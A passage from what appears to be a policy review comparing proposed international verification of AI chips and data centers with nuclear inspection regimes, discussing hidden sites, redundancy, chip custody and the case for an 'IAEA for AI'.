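Baker argues that AI inspections could face difficulties no worse than those states have already overcome in negotiating nuclear inspections, such as secrecy, cost and missing legal powers. This would require researchers to develop private, secure and affordable ways of checking what chips do, and governments to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, initially covering only research and experimental reactors.

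Baker's argument is persuasive about what governments might accept but less so about hidden chips, where it relies on a protocol that few states have tested. He also acknowledges that nuclear treaties followed clear demonstrations of the danger, while some AI risks were still speculative when he wrote.

Baker and colleagues (2025) put more weight on redundancy. A state determined to cheat would have to defeat several different methods at once, and each extra accomplice would increase the risk of a leak. This works well at a declared data center. At a hidden one, nobody has installed taps or sensors, so inspectors would have only chip accounting records, satellite images and human sources. Hidden sites also gave nuclear inspectors the most trouble.

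Some designers of data center monitoring systems consider trusted chip tracking essential because their own systems can't detect a violation in a building that the other side doesn't know exists. They think, with good reason, that the obstacles to tracking are more political than technical. Engineers already know how to seal a crate, query a key and count scrap, while governments have not agreed to open their factories or accept challenge inspections. But even if governments consented to inspections of suspicious buildings, inspectors would still have to pick out a 1,000-chip site among thousands of hospitals and supermarkets.

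Krawec reports that critics have often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable, citing differences in technology, enforceability and the role of states. She takes no side on whether such an agency should exist and argues for judging individual tools instead. For custody, the technology objection is the weakest, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal and identify. The enforceability objection is stronger. The IAEA mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons, under a treaty that the major powers support, whereas a chip treaty would have to bind the major powers themselves.
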